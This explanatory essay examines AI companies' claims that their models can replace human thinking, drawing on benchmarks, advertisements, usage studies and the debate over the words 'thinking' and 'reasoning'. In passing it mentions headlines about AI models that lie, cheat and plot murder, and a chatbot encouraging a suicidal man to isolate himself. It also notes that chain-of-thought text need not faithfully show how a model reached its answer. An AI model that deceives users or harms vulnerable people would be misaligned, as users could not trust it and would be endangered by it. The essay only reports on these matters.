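# AI companies' claims to replace human thinking, and the evidence for them

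## Three kinds of claim about AI and human thinking

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) sell it largely as a way of getting thinking done. Their models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, can draft a contract or work through a proof, and the companies often present them in advertisements, at launch events and in forecasts as able to do such work in a person's place. This messaging is partly accurate. Arguments about it tend to conflate three statements that each need their own evidence: that a model can do a task, that a person can safely leave the task to it, and that the person ends up better off.

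### Frontier labs and their audiences

The companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs, or frontier AI companies (Arnold and Greenblatt, *Frontier AI Companies*). Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo from a US think tank, counted seven frontier models at the time of writing and warned that the set constantly changes. The labs address buyers, investors, governments and the general public, often all at once. Their advertisements reach people who don't read technical documents. Foley (2026) criticized one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's controversial ChatGPT-6 Astra advert paints a sad vision of the future*. A launch post, the web page that announces a model, mixes test scores with praise from customers. A system card is a longer document about a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System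 Card* (2026), for example, has chapters on training data, biological and cyber capabilities, and safeguards. Executives also give interviews and briefings. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told reporters that people might come to see Astra as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches humans across most or all mental work (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Companies that sell shares to the public also describe their products in securities filings, where a false statement can bring legal liability.

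### Capability, substitution and benefit

A capability claim is a statement about what a model can do by itself, usually supported by a test score. A substitution claim is a statement or suggestion that a model can do some of a person's thinking for them, so that they don't need to do it or check it. A benefit claim is a statement that people will work, learn or decide better with the model than without it.

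A single launch post can make more than one kind of claim. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post of September 2026, makes a capability claim when it reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A few lines later, it says that "you can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". This leans towards a substitution claim, though "greater" doesn't specify how much confidence is justified, and the post later says that the model waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* made a benefit claim, promising users that they could "get more done" within their usage limits.

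For example, a manager might have to send her head office a sales report every quarter and use a model to draft it from the figures. The capability claim is that the model writes good sales reports. The substitution claim is that she can hand in the draft unread. The benefit claim is that she and her firm are better off for using the model.

Suppose experienced analysts compare the model's reports with reports by human colleagues, without knowing which is which, and usually prefer the model's. The capability claim is then true. Suppose also that one in ten of the model's reports contains a wrong figure. The analysts may still be right to prefer the model's reports, because they are clearer and the human ones have mistakes too, but the manager does not know which of them contain the wrong figures.

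Suppose writing the report herself takes four hours, checking a draft takes one, and redoing a faulty draft takes the full four. If one draft in ten is faulty and she checks every draft and catches every fault, she spends an average of 1 + (0.1 × 4) = 1.4 hours per report. If she hands the drafts in unread, she spends no time, but the firm bears the damage from one wrong report in ten. Skipping the check is worthwhile only if that damage is worth less than 14 hours of her time, since 0.1 × 14 = 1.4. If only one draft in a hundred is faulty, the break-even point rises to 104 hours. So the same model's drafts may be good enough to use unread in an internal newsletter but not in a statement to the bank. If the reports she wrote herself contained just as many serious errors, handing in unread drafts would expose the firm to no more of them than before.

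The benefit claim and the substitution claim can each be true without the other. A manager who checks every draft still saves 2.6 hours a quarter. If the drafts became so reliable that she no longer needed to read them, she might still not benefit. Writing the report used to be how she noticed that a large customer had halved its orders, and now she would learn of it only when the customer left. Or head office might see that reports take less time to produce and ask for one every week, even though nobody there would read them.

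### What would test each claim

| Claim | In the sales example | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model writes good reports | Benchmarks and blind grading by experts |
| Substitution | The manager can hand in a draft unread | Error rates in real use, the harm errors do, and the cost of checking |
| Benefit | She and her firm are better off | Randomized trials on users |

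A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Every model gets the same tasks, which allows comparison between models and over time. A computer can score answers that are numbers or code, but a sales report has no single right answer, so scoring it requires people who know the trade.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, built a benchmark of that sort for OpenAI. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and by humans, spending over an hour on each comparison. The best model then, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of cases. Digital Watch's *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 for professional knowledge work* reports that OpenAI's later model surpassed the professionals. The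 benchmark provides good evidence for a capability claim, much better than an exam score, but its tasks came with complete instructions and allowed a single attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that people in real jobs often have to work out what the task is, and they found that the models did worse when given less context.

Benchmarks can mislead in both directions. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) explains that scores can be too high because labs train models on exercises that resemble the tests, and because test environments leave out the complications of real work. It adds that scores can also be too low, for instance when a website's anti-robot check stops a model for reasons unrelated to its ability. *Beyond the AI hype*, a guide for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, repeats the critics' point that a model scoring in the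 90th percentile on the bar exam has not shown that it can practise law. But the guide concludes from direct comparisons with human experts in medicine, law and science that the abilities are real. The two points are compatible because the doubt about legal practice is mostly about substitution.

Testing a claim of substitution requires a different kind of measurement. A top grade on a typical task reveals little about how often the model fails, how bad the failures are, or how long a person needs to find them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research, describes an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) that wrote working code. People still had to put significant effort into the code before a real project could use it, because of faults in its documentation, formatting and quality.

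*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) comes closer to the manager's problem. The three Microsoft researchers gave 19 language models real documents from 52 professional fields and asked for edits that a further instruction could reverse. In one task, the model had to split an accounting ledger into a file for each type of expense, then merge the files back in date order. A faultless model would return the original ledger, so any difference counted as damage. After 20 instructions, three leading models had damaged a quarter of the content on average. The best of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8% after two instructions and 80.9% after 20. It met the researchers' standard for readiness, 98% after 20 instructions, in only 11 of the 52 fields. But 17 of the 19 models kept Python code files intact. A substitution claim can evidently hold for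 some kinds of work but not others.

The experiment is limited as evidence about delegation today. It was a simulation in which nobody looked at the documents between steps, though a sensible user might. The percentages date from early 2026, and the labs have since replaced the models. The more durable finding is that short tests poorly predicted performance on long jobs. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two instructions but 16 points apart after twenty. Laban and colleagues also describe the errors as sparse but severe, which makes checking slow because a reader has to go through a great deal of correct text to find them.

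The benefit of substituting a model for a person depends on how long it takes to check the model's work. When Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time and money models could save, their main scenario had an expert review each output, ask the model again if it was poor, and do the work personally if nothing usable came back. They also modelled using outputs without review. A company can therefore claim a saving based on the main scenario without implying that nobody needs to read the output. That saving is still calculated from test results, which cannot show what people will do with the tool.

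To measure how AI affects people's work, researchers use a randomized trial, which assigns people by chance to work with or without the AI and then compares their results. The groups should be alike on average in everything else, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the AI. Without random assignment, a firm whose best analysts took up the tool first would find that AI users write better reports even if the tool did nothing. Users' own accounts also leave the AI's effect uncertain. Digital Watch reports that users of OpenAI's models say they save 40 to 60 minutes a day, which may be right, but they are estimating how long the work would have taken without AI.

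Trials also have weaknesses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, warns that people in the group without AI may use it anyway and that a company may update the model during the trial. It advises treating a single study as information about one configuration of model, task and users. This makes benefit claims hard to test when a product launches, because recruiting people and watching them work takes time, and the lab may be selling a better product by the time the results are out.

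The trial's choice of measure matters as much as how it assigns people. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines the usefulness of an AI system as U = C(after) − C(before), where C is a set of measures of what a person can do, such as the quality of their decisions or how much they remember. The "before" term can mean two things. Comparing the manager's work with the model to what she could do today without it gives the value of the assistance. Comparing her ability now with her ability before she ever used the model gives the lasting change, and a test of that change has to include how well she does with the model switched off. She might gain on the first measure and lose on the second. A claim of benefit is hard to test if it doesn't specify which comparison it refers to.

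Mondal and Bhardwaj support their case with 28 examples in which systems with strong test results disappointed in use. Some of these involve older prediction software, such as a hospital system that missed 67% of sepsis cases. A collection of failures also cannot show how often good scores lead to good outcomes, but it does show that they do not always do so. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) adds a reason to expect this: models with similar capability scores can behave differently towards their users, and so affect them differently.

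### Implied claims and where exaggeration lies

Companies seldom write "you need not check this", but an advertisement can imply it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, illustrates the difference between express and implied claims with a mouthwash. "ABC Mouthwash prevents colds" is an express claim. "ABC Mouthwash kills the germs that cause colds" implies the same claim, because a reasonable consumer would conclude that the product prevents colds. The advertiser needs proof that it does in either case. Leaving something out can also mislead, as when a bookseller fails to mention that the books are abridged. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) says it judges an advertisement by its overall impression, including pictures and sound. If reasonable people could interpret the advertisement in more than one way, the seller is responsible for any of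 those meanings that is false.

An advertisement might show a sales manager typing a request, closing her laptop and going to her daughter's football match while the report reaches the director. The only on-screen text is "Writes reports in seconds." This explicit claim is about capability and may be true. The pictures imply a substitution claim, and the football match suggests a benefit.

A single word can also imply a prediction. Przegalińska argues in *AI is a marketing trick* that to say a system "understands" something is to predict that it will be reliable and that certain uses of it are appropriate. In her example, a system that understood medical diagnosis should perform reliably across different populations. She also holds the separate and much more contested position that current models understand nothing, but her observation about what buyers will infer from the word does not depend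 on it.

People can therefore exaggerate a model's ability, its readiness for use or its benefit, and it helps to say which. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent" model. In the launch post's own tables, Astra led on many of the individual tests but scored 61.2 on a composite index of intelligence, behind three Claude models, the best of which scored 65.7. That dispute is about ability, so test scores can help to assess it. OpenAI also wrote of "unmatched" speed, accuracy and judgment in demanding professional work. On AutomationBench, one of the professional tests in those tables, Astra's 41.4% was the best result listed, ten points ahead of the next model. But a score of 41.4% does not support reading "unmatched" as "ready to work unsupervised". Critics can make the reverse mistake. A wrong figure in one of the manager's drafts is a good reason to keep reading them,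 but it does not show that the model cannot write a sales report.

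## Advertising AI as a substitute for thinking or as a partner in it

Some advertisements for AI products show a person handing over a piece of work and doing something else, while others show the person keep working on a problem with the model's help. The first kind amounts to a substitution claim, which companies make mostly through pictures and plot. The second is closer to a benefit claim. OpenAI and Microsoft have used both, sometimes for the same product.

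### Work handed over

In November 2026 OpenAI released a film for two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *We Are Living in a Golden Era of Stupid Tech Advertisements* (Cole, 2026), an article in 404 Media, describes the film's office workers, who use AI to produce reports they have put off and hand them to out-of-touch bosses. "No one checks the bot's work," Cole writes. OpenAI's explicit claims are about the models' ability. Its launch post has the heading "A new standard for professional work" and a section on outputs that match industry standards. The film also implies that workers can give such outputs to their bosses without reading them.

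Cole dislikes the film, and her description of the reports as "meaningless" is a judgement, but it is more clear-cut that the film shows no one checking them. It is hard to suppose that the checking happens off screen, even though any short film leaves out most of a job, because someone who has put off a report for too long has little time left to read it.

OpenAI's film for GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier, opens with footage from 1979. *In 1979, Researchers Here Said "Put That There"* (MIT Media Lab, 2026) explains that a user with a magnetic sensor on the wrist pointed at a shape on a wall-sized screen and said "put that there", and the computer worked out from the gesture what "that" and "there" meant. The film then moves to the present, with a request to draw a rocket, model it in the 3D program Blender and put it into a video game, while Astra also orders beef and rice for dinner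 (Foley, Creative Bloq, 2026). Axios reports that Astra also formats a legal contract and books a tennis court.

OpenAI claims that Astra can operate ordinary software by itself. The old footage implies that this is the same idea on a larger scale, but the user now does less. The MIT user chose the object and where it went, and could see at once whether the computer had got it right, while the Astra user chooses little more than "a rocket". That hardly matters for a rocket, since anyone can look at it and ask for another. Formatting a contract is also a modest task, because it doesn't change the wording. But Axios lists other work that OpenAI says Astra can do, including a circuit board layout and a draft tax return. Either of those can look right and be wrong, though calling the tax return a "draft" at least allows for someone to read it.

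The dispute over this film was mostly about artists. Blender is free software with a large community of independent artists, and Foley reports that many of them resented its use to suggest that they were superfluous. The artist whose puma appears on the opening screen of Blender 5.2 said she was disgusted to see her work in the film. Foley also objects that the film reduces creative work to a person alone in a room, talking to a screen. Both objections would stand even if Astra did the work perfectly. A figure from Playco, a games company and OpenAI customer, is more useful for judging Astra's performance. Playco halved the manual fixes in its prototyping, so people still made the other half.

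In "Competitive", Microsoft's October 2026 spot for its Copilot assistant, an office worker called Kyle wants to outdo a colleague. He whispers "make mine beautiful" to his screen and gets extravagant praise. According to iSpot's *Microsoft Copilot TV Spot, 'Competitive'* (2026), an entry in a database of television advertising, Kyle uses Copilot to improve his data analysis in Excel. Cole instead describes a slide presentation and says that Kyle didn't do the work. If iSpot is right, Kyle may have done the analysis himself and delegated only its appearance, which is a much smaller task. His request supports that reading, since "mine" implies that he already has work of his own. The praise counts against it, because it suggests that his colleagues judge analysis by its looks.

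OpenAI's film for India shows delegation more fully than any of the others. Open Magazine's *ChatGPT Does the Job. Abhay Verma Does the Jog* recounts the plot. An employee has just persuaded his boss to approve a campaign when she finds a wrong price in it. He is due on a stage across Mumbai in half an hour, so he starts running. On the way, he tells ChatGPT by voice to draft an email about the mistake, obtain corrected material and send it. ChatGPT also finds the wrong price in other places and helps to update the online shop, while he supervises by glancing at his phone.

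Open Magazine distinguishes between steps that the comedy treats as one. Drafting an email is assistance, but sending it is acting on someone's behalf, and changing a live shop affects customers and money. The magazine asks who verifies the new price, and who is responsible if the software publishes a second error. These are the right questions to ask about a substitution claim. The possible damage grows with each step, and the man who might catch an error is on the stairs while the software works.

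Google's "Dear Sydney", from 2024, is the best-known precedent. A father asks Google's Gemini model to help write his daughter's fan letter to the Olympic hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. He says he is good with words, but this letter has to be just right. The advertisement implies that the model will write a better letter than either of them could. According to Open Magazine, critics replied that personal effort gave the letter its meaning, and Google withdrew the advertisement from Olympics coverage. The critics could have accepted that Gemini writes well, and even that nobody needed to check the letter, and still disputed the benefit, because a child's clumsy letter may be worth more to her and to the athlete than a polished one by a machine.

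It is harder to establish how common such messages are. Zhu, Yao and Lupetti (2026), in *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising*, examined 53 promotional videos from August 2022 to July 2024 for AI products of interest to designers and other creative workers. They divided the videos into 248 segments and labelled the recurring ways of presenting AI. They found that 23 of the videos promised to open skilled work to more people. This category includes both promises to free workers from routine tasks ("let AI do the rest") and promises to enhance the user's own creativity, so the count doesn't show which was more common. In one video, staff get through a deadline and win promotion with a robot's help, a story close to the plot of OpenAI's November film.

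The study's finding that 50 of the 53 videos "mystify" AI depends a good deal on how the researchers counted them. A video could qualify by failing to disclose risks or legal compliance, and only eight videos made any claim about safety, compliance or limits on use. The researchers also decided for themselves what counted as hype, though they looked for good practice as well as bad and found that most videos mixed the two. They classed the words "partner", "companion" and "copilot" as hype because such words give software a human role.

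### The person still at work

Anthropic launched its first brand campaign, "Keep thinking", in September 2025 to promote its Claude models. The campaign began with a 90-second film and ran on streaming services, in newspapers and on the streets of a dozen cities. Axios' *Anthropic launches first brand campaign for Claude* quotes the film's line that there has never been a better time to be a problem solver. Andrew Stirk, the company's head of brand marketing, said that Claude was for people who see AI "not as a shortcut, but as a thinking partner".

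Anthropic's "Keep thinking" campaign pleased people who had disliked earlier AI advertisements. In *AI might finally have its first good ad campaign*, published in the *Independent*, Griffin praised it for offering a plain reason to want the product: there are many problems, and AI makes them easier to solve. Griffin contrasted it with Apple's earlier campaign, in which the actor Bella Ramsey used AI to get the gist of an email and bluff through a meeting. But the slogan commits Anthropic to very little, because it is an instruction to the user. Only evidence about users could show that they follow it, or that they think better with Claude than without.

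OpenAI also put people first in its advertising that autumn. In "Dish", a young man asks ChatGPT for a recipe that will impress his date without making him seem too keen. In "Pull Up", another manages a pull-up with the help of a training plan. afaqs!'s *OpenAI’s ads cast ChatGPT as life’s quiet co-star* notes that the prompts and answers roll past like closing credits, with the software in a supporting role, and Fear, in *Tired of soulless tech branding?*, welcomed the campaign's human focus. The men do the cooking and exercise, but ChatGPT does the planning, which a strict viewer could also call substitution. However, the cook will find out at dinner whether the recipe was any good, while a wrong figure in a clean-looking report, the mistake that worried the sales manager, can go unnoticed for months.

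OpenAI has continued to advertise AI as a partner in thinking as well as a substitute for it. ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s trompe-l’œil billboards turn ChatGPT Images into building illusions* reports that the company pitched its image generator as a "visual thought partner". Five days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described AI in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) as a way for people to pursue ideas that time, cost or lack of expertise had held back. In this description, AI helps people carry out their own ideas. OpenAI also told businesses that they could use Astra in their existing workflows "from day one", without extensive preparation. One of its examples was finding discrepancies in financial statements, where the model provides an additional check on people's work.

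Google has also advertised AI as a partner in thinking. In its 2025 Super Bowl advertisement, "Dream Job", a father rehearses for a job interview by talking to Gemini. The model helps him put his experience into words, and he goes to the interview himself.

Fortune (2025) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, on a companion that "helps you think, plan and dream". In the company's June 2026 advertisement, described in Ads of the World's *Marcel* (2026), a driver called Marcel uses Copilot to keep track of passengers' preferences so that he can choose routes and greetings to suit them.

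Microsoft's advertisement for the 2026 Super Bowl is a less clear case. iSpot's *Microsoft Copilot Super Bowl 2026 TV Spot* (2026) describes a football scout asking Copilot to narrow a list of players using their statistics, pick out those with strong leadership skills, and profile one who is likely to make over a hundred tackles. The chosen player then flattens an assistant coach, and the scout declares, "that's the guy". The scout makes the final choice after seeing the player in action, but he hasn't looked at the players Copilot removed from the list, and it isn't obvious how a spreadsheet of statistics shows leadership. He may therefore have left much of the judgement to Copilot.

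The same companies use both messages. The films about handing work over generally advertise office software, and the films about partnership generally advertise an assistant for private life, though the scout film and "Dear Sydney" are exceptions.

### Critics, audiences and the defence of comedy

Cole argues that such advertisements misread what ordinary people want and find inspiring, and that viewers hate them. The criticism extends beyond ads that present AI as a substitute for thinking to Apple's film about a household screen that intrudes on a family's morning and Meta's use of a David Bowie song about the end of the world. *Who asked for this?* (Cole, 2026), a newsletter published the same day and a year after Anthropic's "Keep thinking", includes Anthropic among the companies whose commercials have depicted their audiences as "lazy, incapable, or doomed".

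System1, a company that measures emotional responses to advertising, showed "Dish" and "Pull Up" to a panel of US consumers. Futurism, citing the trade magazine *Adweek*, calls the results dismal. Ritson, a marketing columnist, blames poor creative quality and weak branding. Both films belong to OpenAI's human-centred campaign, which design journalists had praised. Neither sells AI as a substitute for thinking in the way the 2026 films do, so their failure can't show that audiences reject that idea.

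A larger set of results comes from the 2026 Super Bowl. System1 scores advertisements from 1.0 to 5.9 stars, giving higher scores to those that arouse strong positive feelings. Advertisements with an AI message made up 18% of those shown during the game and averaged 2.1 stars, compared with 2.7 for all the game's advertisements and 2.4 for all US advertising. In MediaPost's *2 Super Bowl Ads From NFL Tops In Creative Effectiveness*, System1's Jon Evans says the AI advertisements scored low because they lacked storytelling, a character to root for and clarity about who they were for.

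Amazon's advertisement for Ring doorbells, in which a neighbourhood's cameras find a lost dog, came sixth in System1's ranking. But Cole cites it as an early example of the advertisements people hate, because it made many viewers think of surveillance. Both may be right, since a panel records a first emotional response, and people can grow angrier about what an advertisement implies after they have talked about it.

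Tests by iSpot, another research company, also suggest that viewers respond more to the particular film than to AI itself. Of two advertisements for ChatGPT features, one scored 26 points above iSpot's norm for AI advertising and the other 12 points below it. About 44% to 45% of viewers of each expressed a strong intention to act on it. iSpot also noticed a shift in OpenAI's later work towards emotional stories that present AI as a "co-creator". The tests measured feelings, brand recall and intentions, but not what viewers came to believe about the product. It would take a survey to find out whether anyone who watched Kyle or the procrastinating office workers concluded that AI output needs no checking.

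The office films can be defended as comedies about work that people would gladly give up, as Open Magazine argues of the Indian film. Hardly anyone sees correcting a price list as meaningful human work, and the hero keeps the parts that need a person: he sells an outrageous idea, handles his boss and performs before an audience. The same defence fits OpenAI's November film, and Cole's own description of the reports supports it. If they really are meaningless, the people who write them would lose no valuable thinking by not writing them, and a mistake in one would do little harm.

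The defence works better for the jokes than for the demonstrations inside them. Viewers can tell that the smugness and gushing praise are exaggerated, but they have no such reason to discount the report that the software produces, because the company wants them to believe that part. OpenAI also offers its models as a standard for professional work in general, much of which is far from meaningless. Open Magazine also observes that somebody has to decide which tasks count as drudgery. The sales manager might well have called her quarterly report drudgery before she learnt that writing it was how she kept track of her customers.

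### What people do with the products

Two labs have published large studies of their users' conversations, which make it possible to compare both advertising messages with ordinary use. In Anthropic's series of reports, the *Anthropic Economic Index*, a Claude model sorts samples of typically about a million conversations into five patterns, so staff don't have to read individual chats. Anthropic groups these patterns into automation, in which the user delegates, and augmentation, in which the user and the model collaborate.

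| Pattern | What it would look like for the sales manager | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | She asks for the report and takes what comes back | Automation |
| Feedback loop | She pastes in each error message from her spreadsheet until the formula works | Automation |
| Task iteration | She and the model revise a draft over several turns | Augmentation |
| Learning | She asks how to interpret a seasonal dip in sales | Augmentation |
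| Validation | She writes the report and asks the model to look for mistakes | Augmentation |

The first edition, in February 2025, classified 57% of conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation. By August 2025, automation led by 49% to 47%, as the share of directive conversations rose from 27% to 39%. Anthropic published that result the same week it launched "Keep thinking". In conversations from November 2025, augmentation led again, by 52% to 45%. In that period, each advertising message described about half of what chat users did.

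OpenAI's study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), used automated classifiers to sort messages from the consumer versions of ChatGPT into "asking" (seeking information or advice), "doing" (requesting a finished output, such as an email or some code) and "expressing" (neither). Asking made up 49% of messages, doing 40% and expressing 11%. Among messages about work, 56% were classed as doing, and most of those requests were for writing. Some of this "doing" is more collaborative than the label suggests, since about two thirds of all writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text that the user had supplied.

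The two studies' categories don't correspond. OpenAI counts a request to polish a paragraph as "doing", but Anthropic might class it as "directive", "iteration" or "validation", depending on how the conversation went. Neither scheme records whether the user read the result critically, which matters most for a substitution claim. A manager who sends one instruction and then spends an hour checking the report against her ledger counts as directive, while one who asks for five changes of tone and never looks at the figures counts as collaborating. The shares therefore show how people divide the work with AI in the chat window, but are only weak evidence of how they divide the thinking.

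They also describe chat assistants of 2024 and 2025, whereas the 2026 films mostly sell agents, which the companies openly present as a way to delegate work. In *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026), a post about its agent for office work, Microsoft promises to show how customers "delegate real work". It gives the example of finance teams that turn forecasts from several workbooks into a "board-ready" memo. The post is marketing and doesn't specify who reads the memo before it goes to the board.

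Anthropic's agents fit its message of AI as a thinking partner less well than its chat assistant does. In an April 2025 study of 500,000 coding interactions, the company classified 79% of those with Claude Code, its programming agent, as automation, compared with 49% of those in the ordinary chat product. Business customers who build Claude into their own software delegated at a similar rate, 77%, in the September 2025 edition of the index. Anthropic's January 2026 pitch for Cowork, an agent for office tasks, was also much closer to selling delegation than to its "Keep thinking" slogan. The company compared using Cowork to leaving messages for a co-worker and played down the back-and-forth.

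Users can delegate the steps of a task and still pay attention. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in. "Thinking partner" may still be a fair description for these programmers, although the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors they missed.

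## Whether "thinking" and "reasoning" describe what the models do

"Thinking" is both a slogan in Anthropic's advertising and the name of a product feature. Several companies label versions of their models "thinking" or "reasoning", and engineers use both words in a fairly precise sense.

### What the label refers to

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. An ordinary model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first writes intermediate text, often long, in which it may split the problem into parts, try an approach, find an error and start again. Engineers call this text a chain of thought. It helps because the model can use each line in writing the next, much as someone multiplying large numbers on paper doesn't have to hold the partial results in her head.

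Developers train models to do this by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation or a piece of code. The model attempts each problem many times, the program marks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to right answers. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Apple, cites DeepSeek's R1 as an openly published example. Because the reward depends on the final answer, this basic scheme does not ensure that the intermediate text is an accurate record of how the model reached that answer.

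The extra text improves some answers and not others. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared thinking models with ordinary ones on six benchmarks. The thinking models were more accurate on four, sometimes because they made fewer logical errors and sometimes because they recovered from errors more often. The ordinary models did better on LogiQA2, which the study classes as a pattern-matching task. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) looked for moments when a model changes its approach partway through an answer. These were rare and did not reliably help. But adding a cue to reconsider raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 32.2% to 40.6%. The cue corrected about 50,600 wrong answers and made 23,500 right answers wrong. It made almost no difference on crosswords.

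### Three readings of "it thinks"

Someone who says that a model thinks may mean that it produces results that a person would have to think to produce, that it works by a process like human thought, or that it understands what the problem is about and why the answer is right. A pocket calculator does the first, but nobody supposes that it divides the way schoolchildren do or understands what a remainder is.

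Calling a menu option "Thinking" requires even less evidence than the claim about results. The company only has to show that the model writes intermediate text and that this improves some of its answers, which a benchmark can establish. But the word also invites the other two readings. Suppose the sales manager chooses the thinking version for her quarterly report, and sees on the screen that it thought for 40 seconds. The time is accurate. If one of her analysts said he had thought about the figures, though, she would assume he had asked himself whether they made sense, and might read his report less closely. The feature's name can therefore lead customers to believe that the model can replace a person's thinking, even if the company has never said so.

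### The case against the vocabulary

The complaint that such words mislead is much older than language models. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized "wishful mnemonics", names for parts of a program that refer to the mental abilities programmers hope to build. He argued that a programmer who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND assumes what he needs to prove, and is more likely to mislead himself than anyone else. McDermott suggested that the programmer call it G0034 instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it understands something. He also thought that the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, should have been called the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

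Following McDermott's advice would keep people from treating a name as evidence that a machine thinks, but it would not settle whether machines can think. If a company renamed its thinking mode G0034, the benchmark gains would stay the same, but the manager would have no reason to imagine that anyone had thought about her figures.

Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue more broadly that generative AI understands nothing, and that describing it in human terms leads people to treat its output as though it came from someone who does. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, they say this harms users and shields the companies from blame. They therefore want writers to describe what the product does, for example by writing that a chatbot "produced inconsistent outputs" instead of that it changed its mind.

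Williams and Tobin-Miyaji support the premise about understanding by pointing out that a language model calculates which word is likely to come next. They conclude that it is not, and cannot be, aware of what the words mean. Their best evidence is that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, gave users conflicting explanations after X temporarily suspended it, and Musk then posted that Grok didn't know the reason. This is a good reason to distrust a model's explanation of its own behaviour, but the argument that a model cannot understand words because it predicts them is weaker. Producing text one word at a time places few limits on the calculations behind each word, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards right answers, which are often not the ones that sound most likely. Philosophers still disagree about whether any such calculation could amount to understanding.

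Researchers have tested whether humanlike wording makes people trust AI more, with mixed results. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, in either humanlike or plain wording chosen at random. The humanlike wording did not increase trust overall, and its effect depended on the product. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Michelle Cohn and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 US adults use a simulated assistant. People rated its information as more accurate when it spoke as well as displaying text, but using "I" instead of "the system" raised the ratings in only one context. Humanlike wording can also reduce trust. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that when a system expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with its medical answers less often and gave more accurate answers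 themselves. None of these experiments tested the word "thinking" on a menu, so the effect that EPIC fears from such labels is plausible but unproven.

The premise about blame depends less on what readers believe about machine minds. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji quote one headline in which ChatGPT "encouraged" a suicidal man to isolate himself, and another in which AI models lie, cheat and plot murder. Neither mentions the company that designed and sold the product. A writer can fix this by naming the company and still use the word "reasoning".

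Defenders of the vocabulary reply that such words describe a function, so what matters is whether the machine performs it. Klowden and Tao (2026) take this approach to "artificial intelligence", which they define by the cognitive tasks that computer tools perform. Plainer words also lose information. "Generates intermediate tokens" applies equally to a model that rambles and to one that works out a proof, and "produced outputs" doesn't distinguish working out a proof from reciting one. Mental words are also hard to avoid. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji themselves write that language models work by "recognizing patterns". The reply is a convincing defence of how engineers talk, but a weaker one for a company whose customers take "thinking" to mean that they don't need to check the output.

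### What the Apple puzzles showed

Shojaee and colleagues wanted to study the models' process as well as their final answers, so they used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves: 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks. A simulator checked every move.

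The researchers compared thinking and ordinary versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and of DeepSeek's model, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better while writing less text. On medium ones, the thinking versions did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. Close to that point, the thinking models began to write less intermediate text, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt, so that they only had to follow it, didn't help.

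*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had therefore marked models as failing puzzles that can't be solved. They removed those cases from a revised version, but noted that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

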